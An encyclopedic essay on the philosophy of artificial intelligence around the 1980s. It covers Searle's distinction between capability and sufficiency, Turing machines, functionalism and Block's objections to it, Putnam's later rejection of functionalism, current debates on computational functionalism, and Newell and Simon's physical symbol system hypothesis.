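# Functionalism, the critics of symbolic AI and machine understanding: the philosophy of artificial intelligence in the 1980s

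## The questions, the terms and the positions around 1980

The philosophy of artificial intelligence is about whether machines can think, understand or have other mental states, and what the answer would imply about human minds. The field took much of its present shape between the late 1970s and about 1990. During that time, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists argued about the programs AI laboratories were producing and about functionalism, a theory that allows a mind, in principle, to run on hardware quite unlike a brain.

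The dispute ran two questions together. The first, about capability, was whether a machine that follows explicit rules could do everything a mind does, such as hold a conversation, recognise a face or plan a journey. The second, about sufficiency, was whether a machine that did all that would thereby understand anything. A desk adding machine shows how the answers can differ. It is capable within its narrow field, adding more reliably than most people, yet hardly anyone believes that it knows what a number is. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle used the example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he granted that his own adding machine could calculate but denied that it had any mental states. The example proves nothing about a machine with the full range of human abilities, which is the case people disagreed about.

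Searle ended his paper by distinguishing several versions of the question "Could a machine think?" He wrote that a machine can think, because human beings are machines, and that a man-made machine could too if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought. Even a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, since brains also fit that description. He answered no only when he asked whether something could think solely because it runs the right program. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), sorted AI's critics along similar lines. Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had disputed that rules could produce intelligent performance, while Searle disputed that such performance would amount to conscious intelligence.

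### Programs, Turing machines and formal symbols

A program is a finite list of instructions so explicit that following them takes no judgement. Running one does not require electronics. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person carries out by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that person need not know how to play chess, or even that a string such as "N–QB7" is a move. Philosophers use "implementation" for the relation between an abstract program and the physical system that runs it, whether a clerk with a pencil or a silicon chip.

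A Turing machine is a very simple model of rule-following. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a list of rules. Each rule takes the machine's current state and the mark under the head, and fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and what state it enters. Five rules are enough to add two numbers written as strokes. Suppose the tape holds two strokes, a blank and three strokes, with blanks on either side, and the head starts in state A on the leftmost stroke:

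| State | Mark under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move right | A |
| A | blank | write a stroke, move right | B |
| B | stroke | move right | B |
| B | blank | move left | C |
| C | stroke | erase it | stop |

The head moves to the gap, fills it, runs on to the end of the row and erases the last stroke. Five strokes remain, so the machine has added two and three. But the rules depend only on whether a square has a mark in it. None of them mentions a number, and someone who had never heard of arithmetic could describe the same run as closing a gap in a row of marks. The symbols are formal in the sense that what happens to them depends on their shape and arrangement and never on what they mean.

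Two results from the 1930s, which Churchland and Churchland explain, made such machines important for the study of mind. According to Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, a finite set of operations, applied repeatedly to its own results, can compute any function for which there is a rote procedure, meaning one that delivers the output for a given input in finite time. Nobody can prove this formally, because "rote procedure" is an intuitive notion, but many lines of evidence support it. Turing then showed that one simple kind of machine, the universal Turing machine, can compute every function that such repeated operations can compute. An ordinary digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can therefore compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. If some such function describes how a person responds to the world, a computer could in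 principle reproduce the responses.

This gave early AI researchers a serious reason to answer yes on capability. But the argument doesn't identify the function, sets no limit on how long the computation might take, and leaves sufficiency open. Hilary Putnam, a Harvard philosopher who had helped to found functionalism, thought the "in principle" answer close to empty because, in one sense, any physical system can be modelled as a computer. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), an issue of the journal Daedalus, he was also gloomy about what AI could do in practice. He took up the biologist François Jacob's picture of evolution as a tinker who keeps trying out spare parts, and inferred that human intelligence may have no master program, only an enormous number of separate devices. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, replied in the same issue that Putnam had jumped from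 one extreme to the other. Dennett argued that a mind could be a gadget, orderly in some places and improvised in others, like much of biology, and that the way to find out was to build models and see where they failed. His logic seems right, since the lack of a master program does not make the number of devices unmanageable, but neither philosopher had any way to estimate that number.

### Meaning, aboutness and experience

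Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. A reader can see that the inference "All glims are torps; this is a glim; so this is a torp" is valid from the pattern of the words alone, without knowing what a glim is. Logic works because rules that refer only to form can guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion, even though truth depends on meaning. Builders of reasoning programs relied on that fact. Their critics answered that a machine could produce valid inferences without knowing what its symbols mean.

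Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something, and it has no special connection with intending. A belief about Paris and a desire for chocolate both have it. Searle gave undirected anxiety and depression as examples of mental states that lack it. Many philosophers distinguish two kinds of intentionality. The word "Paris" on a road sign refers to the city only because people use and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A traveller's belief that Paris lies to the north does not seem to depend on anyone's interpretation, and if so, its intentionality is original. Searle held that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is derived from their programmers and users. Dennett came to reject the distinction, arguing that human intentionality has no deeper source than that of a well-designed artefact.

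Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Philosophers dispute how it is connected with understanding. Searle came to tie the two closely together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who rejects that tie can hold that a program might understand a language without being conscious, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language.

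### The programs the philosophers had in view

The AI of the period consisted mostly of programs written by hand. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum created at MIT in the mid-1960s, picked out keywords in a typed remark and turned the user's phrases back as questions, as a psychotherapist might. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, took typed English commands about simulated toy blocks, moved the blocks and answered questions about them. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle took Schank's work as his main case but said his argument applied equally to SHRDLU, ELIZA and any other Turing-machine simulation of the mind.

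Expert systems were AI's commercial success of the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists, in medicine for example, and wrote down their knowledge as facts and if-then rules, which the program then applied to new cases. In the preface to the Daedalus issue, its editor Stephen Graubard reported broad agreement that expert systems were a technological breakthrough and much less agreement about their value to science. Putnam dismissed them as fast database searchers. He also recalled a well-known AI researcher saying at a symposium that machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program, and replied that its programmers had to revise it for each new story. Putnam was an opponent and named no one, but his anecdote shows how far a claim of understanding could exceed what a program did.

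People now most often apply the arguments of the 1980s to language models. A language model is a neural network (a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength) that its developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and use tools. Programmers write the training procedure and the code that runs the network, but not the rules that determine which words it produces. Those rules depend on connection strengths that training has adjusted over a vast number of examples. Churchland and Churchland described the same difference for the much smaller networks of 1990, saying that a trainer can give a network a function that nobody knows how to specify, given sample inputs with the right outputs.

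### The positions

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever material it occurs in. Besides Putnam, the leading functionalists were Jerry Fodor at MIT and David Lewis at Princeton. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon University and John McCarthy at Stanford led symbolic AI, which builds intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. Connectionists, who preferred networks that learn, included the psychologist David Rumelhart, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and, among philosophers, the Churchlands.

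Searle called his target "strong AI", the claim that running the right program is enough for a computer literally to understand. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) clarifies that supporters of strong AI hold that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because in their view thinking is nothing more than running such a program.

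| Position | Holders | Capability: could a rule-following machine do what a mind does? | Sufficiency: would that amount to understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Putnam (at first), Fodor, Lewis | The theory leaves this open, though comparing minds to Turing machines encouraged a yes | Yes, if its inner states play the right causal roles; matching behaviour is not enough |
| Symbolic AI | Newell, Simon, McCarthy | Yes | Yes |
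| Searle's critique | Searle | Yes, at least for the sake of argument | No, not by virtue of the program alone |
| Dreyfus's critique | Dreyfus | No, because skill and common sense do not reduce to rules | Not his main question |
| Dennett's view of belief | Dennett | Probably, and building models is the test | Yes, with the right abilities and organisation; no extra ingredient is missing |
| Connectionism | Rumelhart, Smolensky, the Churchlands | Unlikely in practice with hand-written rules; trained networks have better prospects | For the Churchlands, an open scientific question; Rumelhart and Smolensky wrote mainly about how cognition works |

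The table simplifies some of these positions. Newell and Simon's best-known statement, which Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart quote in Daedalus, is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". Taken literally, that is a claim about action, and so about capability, and the claim about understanding needs separate support. Searle found that support in a 1963 paper in which, on his reading, Newell and Simon claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that people have. He also quoted McCarthy as saying that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle's own yes on capability is firmer than the table suggests, at least for simulation. In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he treated it as obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, and equally obvious that the mind is not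 a program.

Several people belong in more than one row. Dennett was a functionalist who also had his own distinctive theory of belief. Newell and Simon were in effect functionalists, since they thought that brains and computers, though physically different, share a functional description as symbol manipulators. Fodor defended both functionalism and the view that thinking is an operation on symbols, but he had little patience with AI as people practised it. At a debate at Tufts in March 1978, which Dennett recounts in Daedalus, Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the field while Schank and Winograd defended it. By 1988 Putnam had turned against the functionalism he had helped to found, and he was inclined to think that AI had taught no one anything important about the mind.

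The Churchlands took a position between the two camps. They agreed with Searle that passing Turing's test, in which a machine must give typed answers that nobody can tell from a person's, does not establish conscious intelligence. But they thought his argument against symbolic AI failed, and they doubted symbolic AI because its programs performed poorly. Churchland and Churchland report that Dreyfus also allowed that some kind of artificial physical system might think, and denied only that symbols and rules would be enough to produce one.

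### How the debate became public

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints major papers with replies from other researchers, published Searle's paper in September 1980. In it he imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts 27 commentaries in that issue, though Searle later remembered 26. In 1984 he presented the argument to a general audience in the BBC's Reith Lectures, six talks published as *Minds, brains and science* (1984), which George Szamuely reviewed for the *Spectator* in *Brains cause minds* (1984). The Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus* contained fourteen essays by AI researchers, brain scientists and philosophers. Seymour Papert of MIT, a contributor, recalled that nobody at a planning meeting late in 1985 had suggested that connectionism would soon be the main talking point, yet many of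 the contributors ended up writing about it. *Scientific American* printed Searle and the Churchlands side by side in January 1990. McCarthy responded to that exchange in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989). He wondered whether a computer scientist should stay out of a debate among philosophers, but joined in because, he said, Searle had inadvertently made a claim that could be tested empirically. Searle died in September 2025, aged 93, as Semafor reported in *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025).

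## Functionalism: mental states defined by what they do

Functionalists hold that a mental state is pain because of its causal role. Injury tends to cause pain, which tends to cause distress, a wish for it to stop and, unless something holds the sufferer back, wincing or moaning. Whatever state plays this role in a creature is that creature's pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the idea back to Aristotle, but philosophers worked it out in detail only in the last third of the twentieth century, largely in reaction to two other theories.

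### Behaviourism and the identity theory

Behaviourists identified a mental state with a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. On this view, wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when offered. But a person who wants an ice cream won't take it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if her desire to lose weight is stronger. So the definition of the desire has to mention beliefs and other desires, which behaviourists had hoped to avoid. Ned Block gives this example in *What Is Functionalism?* (2007), an essay first published in 1980. He also recalls Putnam's community of perfect actors, who are in pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who are not. They would show that pain behaviour is not necessary for pain, and equally perfect pretenders who feel nothing would show that it is not sufficient.

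Like behaviourists, functionalists linked mental states to stimuli and behaviour. But they treated mental states as real inner causes, whereas behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle had compared them to brittleness, which is just the fact that a thing breaks easily. Functionalists also let the definition of each mental state mention other mental states.

Identity theorists such as J. J. C. Smart agreed that pain is a real inner cause, but held that it is a type of brain state, much as temperature turned out to be the average kinetic energy of molecules. Philosophers' usual example was activity in nerve fibres called C-fibres. A functionalist can accept that every human pain is some event in the brain, but denies that the event's physical make-up is what makes it a pain.

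### A machine with two desires

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the theory with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two states:

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | Emit nothing, go to S2 | Emit a Coke, go to S1 |
| A dime goes in | Emit a Coke, stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel, go to S1 |

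In S1 the machine needs ten cents before it delivers, and in S2 it needs five. A crude functionalist might say that S1 is the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. Block adds that no functionalist believes this of a Coke machine. Functionalists claim that human mental states are states of this general kind, in a much more complicated table.

The table lists what the machine does in S1 when a coin arrives and which state comes next, and that is all there is to being S1. A full description of either S1 or S2 has to mention the other. The mechanism could consist of gears, relays or parts scattered around the world and linked by radio. The entries are also conditional, so a machine that receives only dimes all day is in S1 partly because a nickel would have sent it to S2.

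### Defining pain without mentioning pain

David Lewis gave functionalists a more general way to write such definitions, using a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. Block demonstrates it on a deliberately silly theory: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. The first step is to replace the two mental words with variables and to assert that there are states which fit. With "∃" for "there is", the result is the theory's Ramsey sentence:

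∃x₁ ∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes brow wrinkling)

The second step adds a clause about who has the first state:

y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and y has x₁)

For a full psychological theory T with n mental terms, the definition has the form "y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ; inputs; outputs) and y has x₁]". The right-hand side contains no mental words. Pain and worry help define each other, but the definition is not circular because the variables that replace them are introduced together. Only the words for inputs and outputs connect the structure to the world.

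As Block points out, somebody could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two inner states that satisfy the toy definition. The machine would feel no pain. Functionalists reply that the toy theory leaves out too much. They believe that for some adequate theory, being in pain is nothing more than meeting its definition, but they disagree about which theory that is.

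### Three versions, and what each implies about a computer

Putnam developed machine functionalism in the 1960s and offered it as an empirical hypothesis in *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967. On this hypothesis, a creature that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton, a system with a table that gives the probability of each next state and output. The table must be of a suitable kind, and the creature is in pain when its sensory inputs fall within a certain set. Putnam expected a suitable table to include an ordering of preferences and some ability to learn from experience, and he wanted the creature to have sensors that signal damage to its body. A computer that met these conditions would feel pain, whatever it was made of, but one without damage sensors would not, however well it talked about pain. The simplest form of the theory, which equates each mental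 state with one state of the table, cannot explain how a person can have a toothache and also believe that it is Tuesday, because a machine is in only one table state at a time. Most later functionalists switched to Ramsey sentences for that reason.

Commonsense functionalists, led by Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, take T to be the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows. If they are right, a computer has beliefs and pains when its inner states stand in roughly the familiar relations to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour, however it is built. Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold, so it is unclear how far a computer that only exchanges text would fall short. He also said that "pain" names whatever state fills the role, which could be one physical state in people and another in a machine, just as "the winning number" picks out different numbers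 in different draws. He still agreed that *having* pain is a functional property, so his view about what "pain" names does not change whether a computer could have it.

Platitudes are a weak basis for defining mental states, though. Block notes that wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin at once, yet common sense includes almost nothing about its causes and effects. Two different tastes of this kind would satisfy the same platitudes, so the theory would wrongly treat them as one.

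Psychofunctionalists, among them Fodor, take T from scientific psychology, including unconscious processes such as the decay of memory traces. This is the strictest version of functionalism, because a computer shares human mental states only if it processes information as people do, at the level of detail that psychologists describe, although its hardware can be different.

None of the three versions implies that passing a conversation test is enough for having a mind. A second Coke machine could have three states. Two of them, A and B, both wait for ten cents, and each dime sells a Coke and switches the machine from A to B or back. A nickel in either state leads to C, where any coin produces a Coke with the correct change and returns the machine to A. Customers could not tell this machine from the two-state one, yet the two-state machine has nothing corresponding to the difference between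 A and B. If having a mind depended on that difference, the two-state machine would lack a mind even though it behaved identically. A conversation is evidence, sometimes good evidence, about a system's inner states, but functionalists define the mind by the states themselves. Block later made the same point with an imaginary machine that looks up all its replies.

### Does one mind fit many materials?

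Putnam's main weapon against the identity theory was multiple realizability, the possibility that one kind of mental state occurs in systems made of different materials. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is a type of physical state, then all creatures in pain, and only they, are in that state.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can feel pain, and perhaps extraterrestrials can too.
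3. It is very unlikely that they all share a physical state found only in creatures in pain.
4. So pain is probably not a type of physical state.

Lewis and Jaegwon Kim rejected the first premise, suggesting that pain might be one brain state in dogs and another in people. Block replied that this leaves out what the two states have in common that makes them both pain. The second premise depends on judging minds by behaviour. Putnam wrote that octopuses certainly feel pain, and his only argument was the general point that similar behaviour suggests similar organisation. That inference seems reasonable for octopuses, but applying it to androids assumes much of what is in dispute.

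The third premise has been challenged the most. A difference in material is not enough to support it, since wood and metal can have the same temperature. Putnam pointed out that octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so a common physical basis for pain was possible. But he added that identity theorists need such a coincidence for every mental state, and that a single exception, such as hunger, would refute the theory. More recently, William Bechtel, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have argued that neuroscientists sort brain states more coarsely than the early functionalists assumed, and that few actual creatures share our organisation without sharing much of our biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Rosa Cao's suggestion that hormones and other bodily processes help to fill the roles, which would mean that fewer materials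 could do so.

The octopus is weak evidence about whether computers can have mental states, because its nervous system is made of living neurons, as ours is. Silicon looks like a candidate because a machine table can run on almost anything, but that helps only if mental states resemble states of a machine table. The boldest form of multiple realizability is therefore more a consequence of functionalism than an independent reason to believe it. Block thought the argument from multiple realizability against the identity theory was a good one, and he presented it as shifting the burden of proof.

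### The nation of China

Block sided with functionalists against their rivals but argued that they faced the same troubles. He imagined an artificial body that looks human from the outside and has a crowd of tiny men in its head. Each man's only job is to handle one square of the table that describes some real person. For example, when a card on the wall shows the letter G and the light for input 17 comes on, one man presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Block then replaced the men with the people of China, whom he put at a billion. Each citizen gets a two-way radio, satellites display the current letter to everyone, and the population runs the body for an hour. Popular retellings usually have each citizen imitate a neuron. Block mentioned something like that only in a note, with little men instead of citizens, and thought that our intuitions are less clear in that case.

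The absent-qualia argument takes its name from qualia, the felt qualities of experience:

1. According to machine functionalists, a given experience, such as a particular pain, is identical with a certain state of the table.
2. The nation could be in that state.
3. There is reason to doubt that being the nation feels like anything.
4. So there is reason to doubt that the experience is identical with the state.

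Block answered several objections in advance. One was that the nation is too slow to have a mind. He imagined intelligent aliens whose conversations humans could follow only in time-lapse films, and saw no reason to deny them minds. Putnam's hypothesis offered a different defence because it excluded any creature whose parts could feel pain by themselves, a condition meant to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single sufferer. Against this, Block described colonists on a distant world whose food and air consist of "atoms" built from minute spaceships, with crews that imitate elementary particles. After a few years the colonists' bodies would consist mostly of such ships. It is hard to believe that they would stop feeling anything, so having conscious parts cannot be what disqualifies the nation.

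The argument then depends on the third premise, and Block knew that intuitions about it were fragile. Brain tissue seems no more capable of feeling than a crowd does. He answered that we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about nations. The artificial body's wincing doesn't provide it, because we can explain the wincing by saying that the designers built the body to imitate a person. This is a fair reason to withhold belief that the nation has feelings, but it gives no reason to think that the nation feels nothing.

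Block also allowed that if the nation reproduced the processes of human psychology, and not just the commonsense roles, there would be good reason to credit it with beliefs and memories. He doubted only that it would have experiences. A reader who thinks that understanding does not require consciousness can accept Block's argument and still hold that the right program would understand.

### Too many minds or too few

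Block calls a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them. Behaviourism is liberal because it attributes to perfect pretenders the mental states they fake. The identity theory is chauvinist because it denies mental states to creatures without brains like ours. In Block's view, commonsense functionalism is also liberal, because it attributes mental states to the nation of China.

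Psychofunctionalists can avoid that by requiring human information processing, at least for the states that psychology covers. But suppose we trade with Martians and enjoy their novels and films, then discover that they rely on stored memories where we compute, and that they reason from many axioms with few rules, while we use few axioms and many rules. Psychofunctionalists would have to say that the Martians have no beliefs, which seems absurd. A universal psychology that covers every kind of mind would avoid this conclusion, but Block thought nobody could yet tell whether such a science was possible.

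The same difficulty returns with inputs and outputs. If functionalists describe them as nerve impulses, they exclude machines, and if they describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, they exclude anything shaped like a snake. If they instead just number the inputs and outputs without saying what they are, Block says, a rich enough sheik could arrange Bolivia's economy so that its credits, debits and growth rates matched the structure of his own mind, and functionalists would have to say that the economy was thinking. Block could see no description that would avoid both excluding things that have minds and including things that don't. He put this to functionalists as a challenge and did not claim to have refuted them.

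### How functionalists answer Block

Some functionalists accept that the nation would have experiences. Dennett and William Lycan attribute our reluctance to agree to prejudice against things that react slowly or have widely scattered parts. This reply is consistent and explains the intuition away, but it gives no new reason to believe that the nation has feelings. Sydney Shoemaker tried to supply one by arguing that if a functional duplicate of a person could lack all feeling, it would be just as convinced of its pains as we are of ours, and we could not know that we were any different. Block thought this argument was fallacious.

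Other functionalists require more detailed roles. Austen Clark identified each colour experience by its similarities to others, so a very reddish orange experience is partly defined by people judging it closer to red than to orange. Lycan observed that whatever fills a role at one level, such as a neuron, can also have a role at the level below, so functionalists can require a match at several levels. These requirements would rule out a crude imitation, but a large enough population could in principle follow a table, however detailed, and it would still be doubtful whether the population felt anything. Each extra requirement also makes it harder for Martians to qualify as having mental states.

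A further reply is that a state must have the right history or purpose. A heart is for pumping blood because that is what hearts evolved to do, and perhaps a belief needs a purpose of the same kind. Lycan favoured such a requirement, and Ruth Millikan built a theory of language and thought on biological purposes. The requirement would exclude accidental matches and possibly the sheik's economy. The nation of China is harder to exclude, since its organisers gave every citizen a purpose, and a functionalist would have to explain why purposes from evolution count and those from officials do not. A strict history requirement also has the awkward result that a newly created, cell-for-cell copy of a living person would have no thoughts at all. Block used such a copy to make a more limited point, that it could not remember the original's bar mitzvah.

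### Why Putnam changed his mind

Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, holds Putnam largely responsible for the demise of his own doctrine. Putnam set out his case against it at length in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He had earlier argued that one mental state can occur in many kinds of hardware. As Earman (1992) explains in *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations*, Putnam then turned this argument against his own view by saying that one mental state can occur in many kinds of software too.

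A small child, a zoologist and a speaker of Thai can all believe that there are cats nearby, but they would accept different evidence for that belief and draw different conclusions from it. A computational state is defined by its relations to the other states of a program, and those relations differ among these three people. They therefore share no single computational state, so the belief cannot be identical with one.

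The natural repair is to group the different states together as equivalent, but functionalists then have to say what makes them equivalent. The obvious answer, that the states all mean the same thing, relies on the notion functionalists had set out to explain. Putnam thought that judging sameness of meaning requires interpreting a whole person in a setting, and that no formula over programs could replace this interpretation. He also argued that meaning depends partly on the environment. People on an imaginary twin of Earth, where a different chemical fills the rivers, could have exactly what we have in our heads and still mean something else by "water". Reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1989, the philosopher Ian Hacking found the details of this example less compelling than its conclusion, that meanings are not in the head.

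Functionalists have partial answers to Putnam's argument. Lewis and Shoemaker held that a creature can share a belief if it fits the theory approximately, though nobody has said precisely how close the fit must be. Others extend the causal role outside the body, so that a belief about water involves dealings with actual water. Putnam still allowed that mental states might depend on computational ones, and Hacking expected cognitive scientists to be less troubled than they feared, because they explain abilities piece by piece and do not need one theory of everything. The argument also does not imply that computers cannot have beliefs. If very different programs can share a belief, an unfamiliar machine might share it too. But Putnam undermined the hope of settling whether a machine has a belief by finding the particular state in its program that corresponds to that belief.

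### What "computational functionalism" means now

The recent dispute is mainly about consciousness, and its participants don't all mean the same thing by "computational functionalism". According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), writers confuse it with functionalism in general. The paper reserves the term for the narrower thesis that the functional roles are computational, and distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism by the level of organisation each treats as critical.

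Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two views of what a mind depends on, and the difference matters for conversation tests. On the first, which they associate with Turing, a mind depends only on which outputs follow which inputs. On the second, which they find in David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, it also depends on how the outputs are produced. Two sorting programs can return the same ordered list by different procedures, and on the second view that difference could matter to consciousness. Campero and colleagues add that computational functionalism might be true and digital computers still not be conscious, if the necessary computation is analogue. The theory might also be false and some computers still be conscious, if their hardware had the right non-computational features.

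Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argues against the view that computation could constitute consciousness. He objects that physical facts alone do not determine which computation a system performs, because an observer has to choose the system's boundaries and decide what counts as a state. Putnam had earlier raised a related worry with a proof that any object runs any automaton. Bishop ties consciousness to metabolism but does not rule out artificial consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concedes that computational functionalism becomes trivial if any mapping from physical states to a program counts, and defends a version that requires the organisation to be physically present, independent of an observer's interpretation. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) is more conciliatory and suggests that biology could help identify which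 kinds of information processing matter.

The defenders' version is close to the functionalism Block described, which holds that inner states are real. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) applies it to simulated brains and artificial systems. To be conscious, they must reproduce a conscious system's internal causal organisation as well as its outward behaviour. By that standard, a language model's fluent account of its own feelings would not be enough to make it conscious.

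## Symbolic AI's central claim: thinking is the manipulation of symbols

Functionalists held that a mind is a matter of causal organisation, but most left the details of that organisation to others. Newell and Simon proposed some in their lecture on receiving the Turing Award in October 1975, where they argued that intelligence comes from building and transforming structures of symbols. The published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), became the standard statement of symbolic AI.

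### The physical symbol system hypothesis

For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a pattern of charges in a computer's memory. Symbols form expressions when they are physically related in some way, for instance by being next to each other. A physical symbol system contains a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. It exists in a world that also contains things other than expressions.

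An expression *designates* an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Suppose a hotel's computer can use the stored expression HEATER-12 to switch the heater in room 12 on and off. Then HEATER-12 designates that heater. If the computer can also use the stored expression WARM-12 to run the routine that heats the room, it can interpret WARM-12.

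Newell and Simon added some further conditions. A symbol can designate any expression at all, the system has expressions for all its own processes, and it can build and alter expressions without restriction. Expressions last until something changes them, and there is practically no limit on their number. General-purpose computers come close to meeting these conditions, as Newell and Simon intended. They were not proposing a new kind of machine, but a hypothesis about a familiar one: that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". This combines two claims:

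- **Necessity:** any system with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.
- **Sufficiency:** any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so that it shows general intelligence.

They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human action. Such behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. The sufficiency claim implies that somebody could in principle reorganise a large enough payroll computer to be intelligent, not that it already is.

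Newell and Simon said that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gives doctors a kind of cause to look for but doesn't guarantee that they will always find it. Their evidence for sufficiency came from AI programs. Chess programs, for example, could at first barely play legally, but within ten or fifteen years were competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychologists who recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Newell and Simon also argued that the hypothesis had no rival, since neither behaviourists nor Gestalt psychologists had shown that the mechanisms they favoured could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

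This was reasonable evidence for pursuing the hypothesis but weak support for so general a claim. Each program worked in a narrow area, and people who solve puzzles in identifiable steps may not recognise faces that way. The lack of a rival hypothesis might only have meant that psychology was young.

The lecture's second hypothesis concerned how symbol systems solve problems. Stating a problem means having a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Generating every candidate is rarely practical. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, estimated that looking ahead through a typical forty-move chess game would involve about 10¹²⁰ possibilities. If a program could pick out three promising moves at each turn, looking five full moves ahead would involve only 59,049. Programs therefore relied on heuristics, rules of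 thumb that usually pick out promising candidates but sometimes miss the best one.

Under symbolic AI's definition of designation, whether an expression designates something depends on causes and effects. This does not fit the description critics often give of symbolic AI, as the view that thinking is nothing but shuffling shapes. In Newell and Simon's history of the idea, logicians had made progress by treating logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and the data on a Turing machine's tape were just strings of marks. Designation arrived in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique in which one list holds the address of another and so gives the program access to it.

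In that example, though, both the address and the list are inside the computer. In a note to a later reprint of Newell and Simon, the editor warns that their "designation" covers only relations within a computer, whereas philosophers usually mean a relation between a system and its environment. This reading seems too strict, since the definition would also cover the hotel heater, but it fairly describes many programs of the time, whose symbols mostly designated other symbols.

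### How rules about shape can respect meaning

Haugeland set out an old difficulty for any theory that explains thinking as rule-following. Whether a rule of reasoning applies to a thought depends on what the thought means. Something in the head therefore seems to have to understand the thought before applying the rule, and the theory must then explain how that inner thinker thinks. The computational answer is that well-chosen rules can depend only on the shapes of symbols and still produce results that make sense.

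Suppose a machine stores strings of marks and has a single rule: if it has a string X, and also a string made of X, an arrow and Y, it adds Y. It starts with the first three of these lines and adds the other two:

1. B
2. B → R
3. R → H
4. R (from 1 and 2)
5. H (from 4 and 3)

The machine only has to compare shapes. But let B mean that the hamburger is burnt, R that the customer refuses it and H that the customer stays hungry, and read the arrow as "if … then". If the first three lines are true, the last two must be true too. The rule is *truth-preserving*, which means it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Whether a rule preserves truth depends on how people read the arrow. If the arrow meant "or", lines 1 and 2 could both be true while line 4 was false, and the machine would still add line 4. The rule preserves truth because the machine's designer chose one that suits the arrow's meaning.

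Haugeland wrote that formal tokens can lead "two lives", one as pieces in a game and the other as statements about the world. A digital computer plays the game automatically. Haugeland used Dennett's term *semantic engine* for a computer that does this under an interpretation that makes consistent sense of the results. According to Haugeland, cognitive scientists believed that people are semantic engines too.

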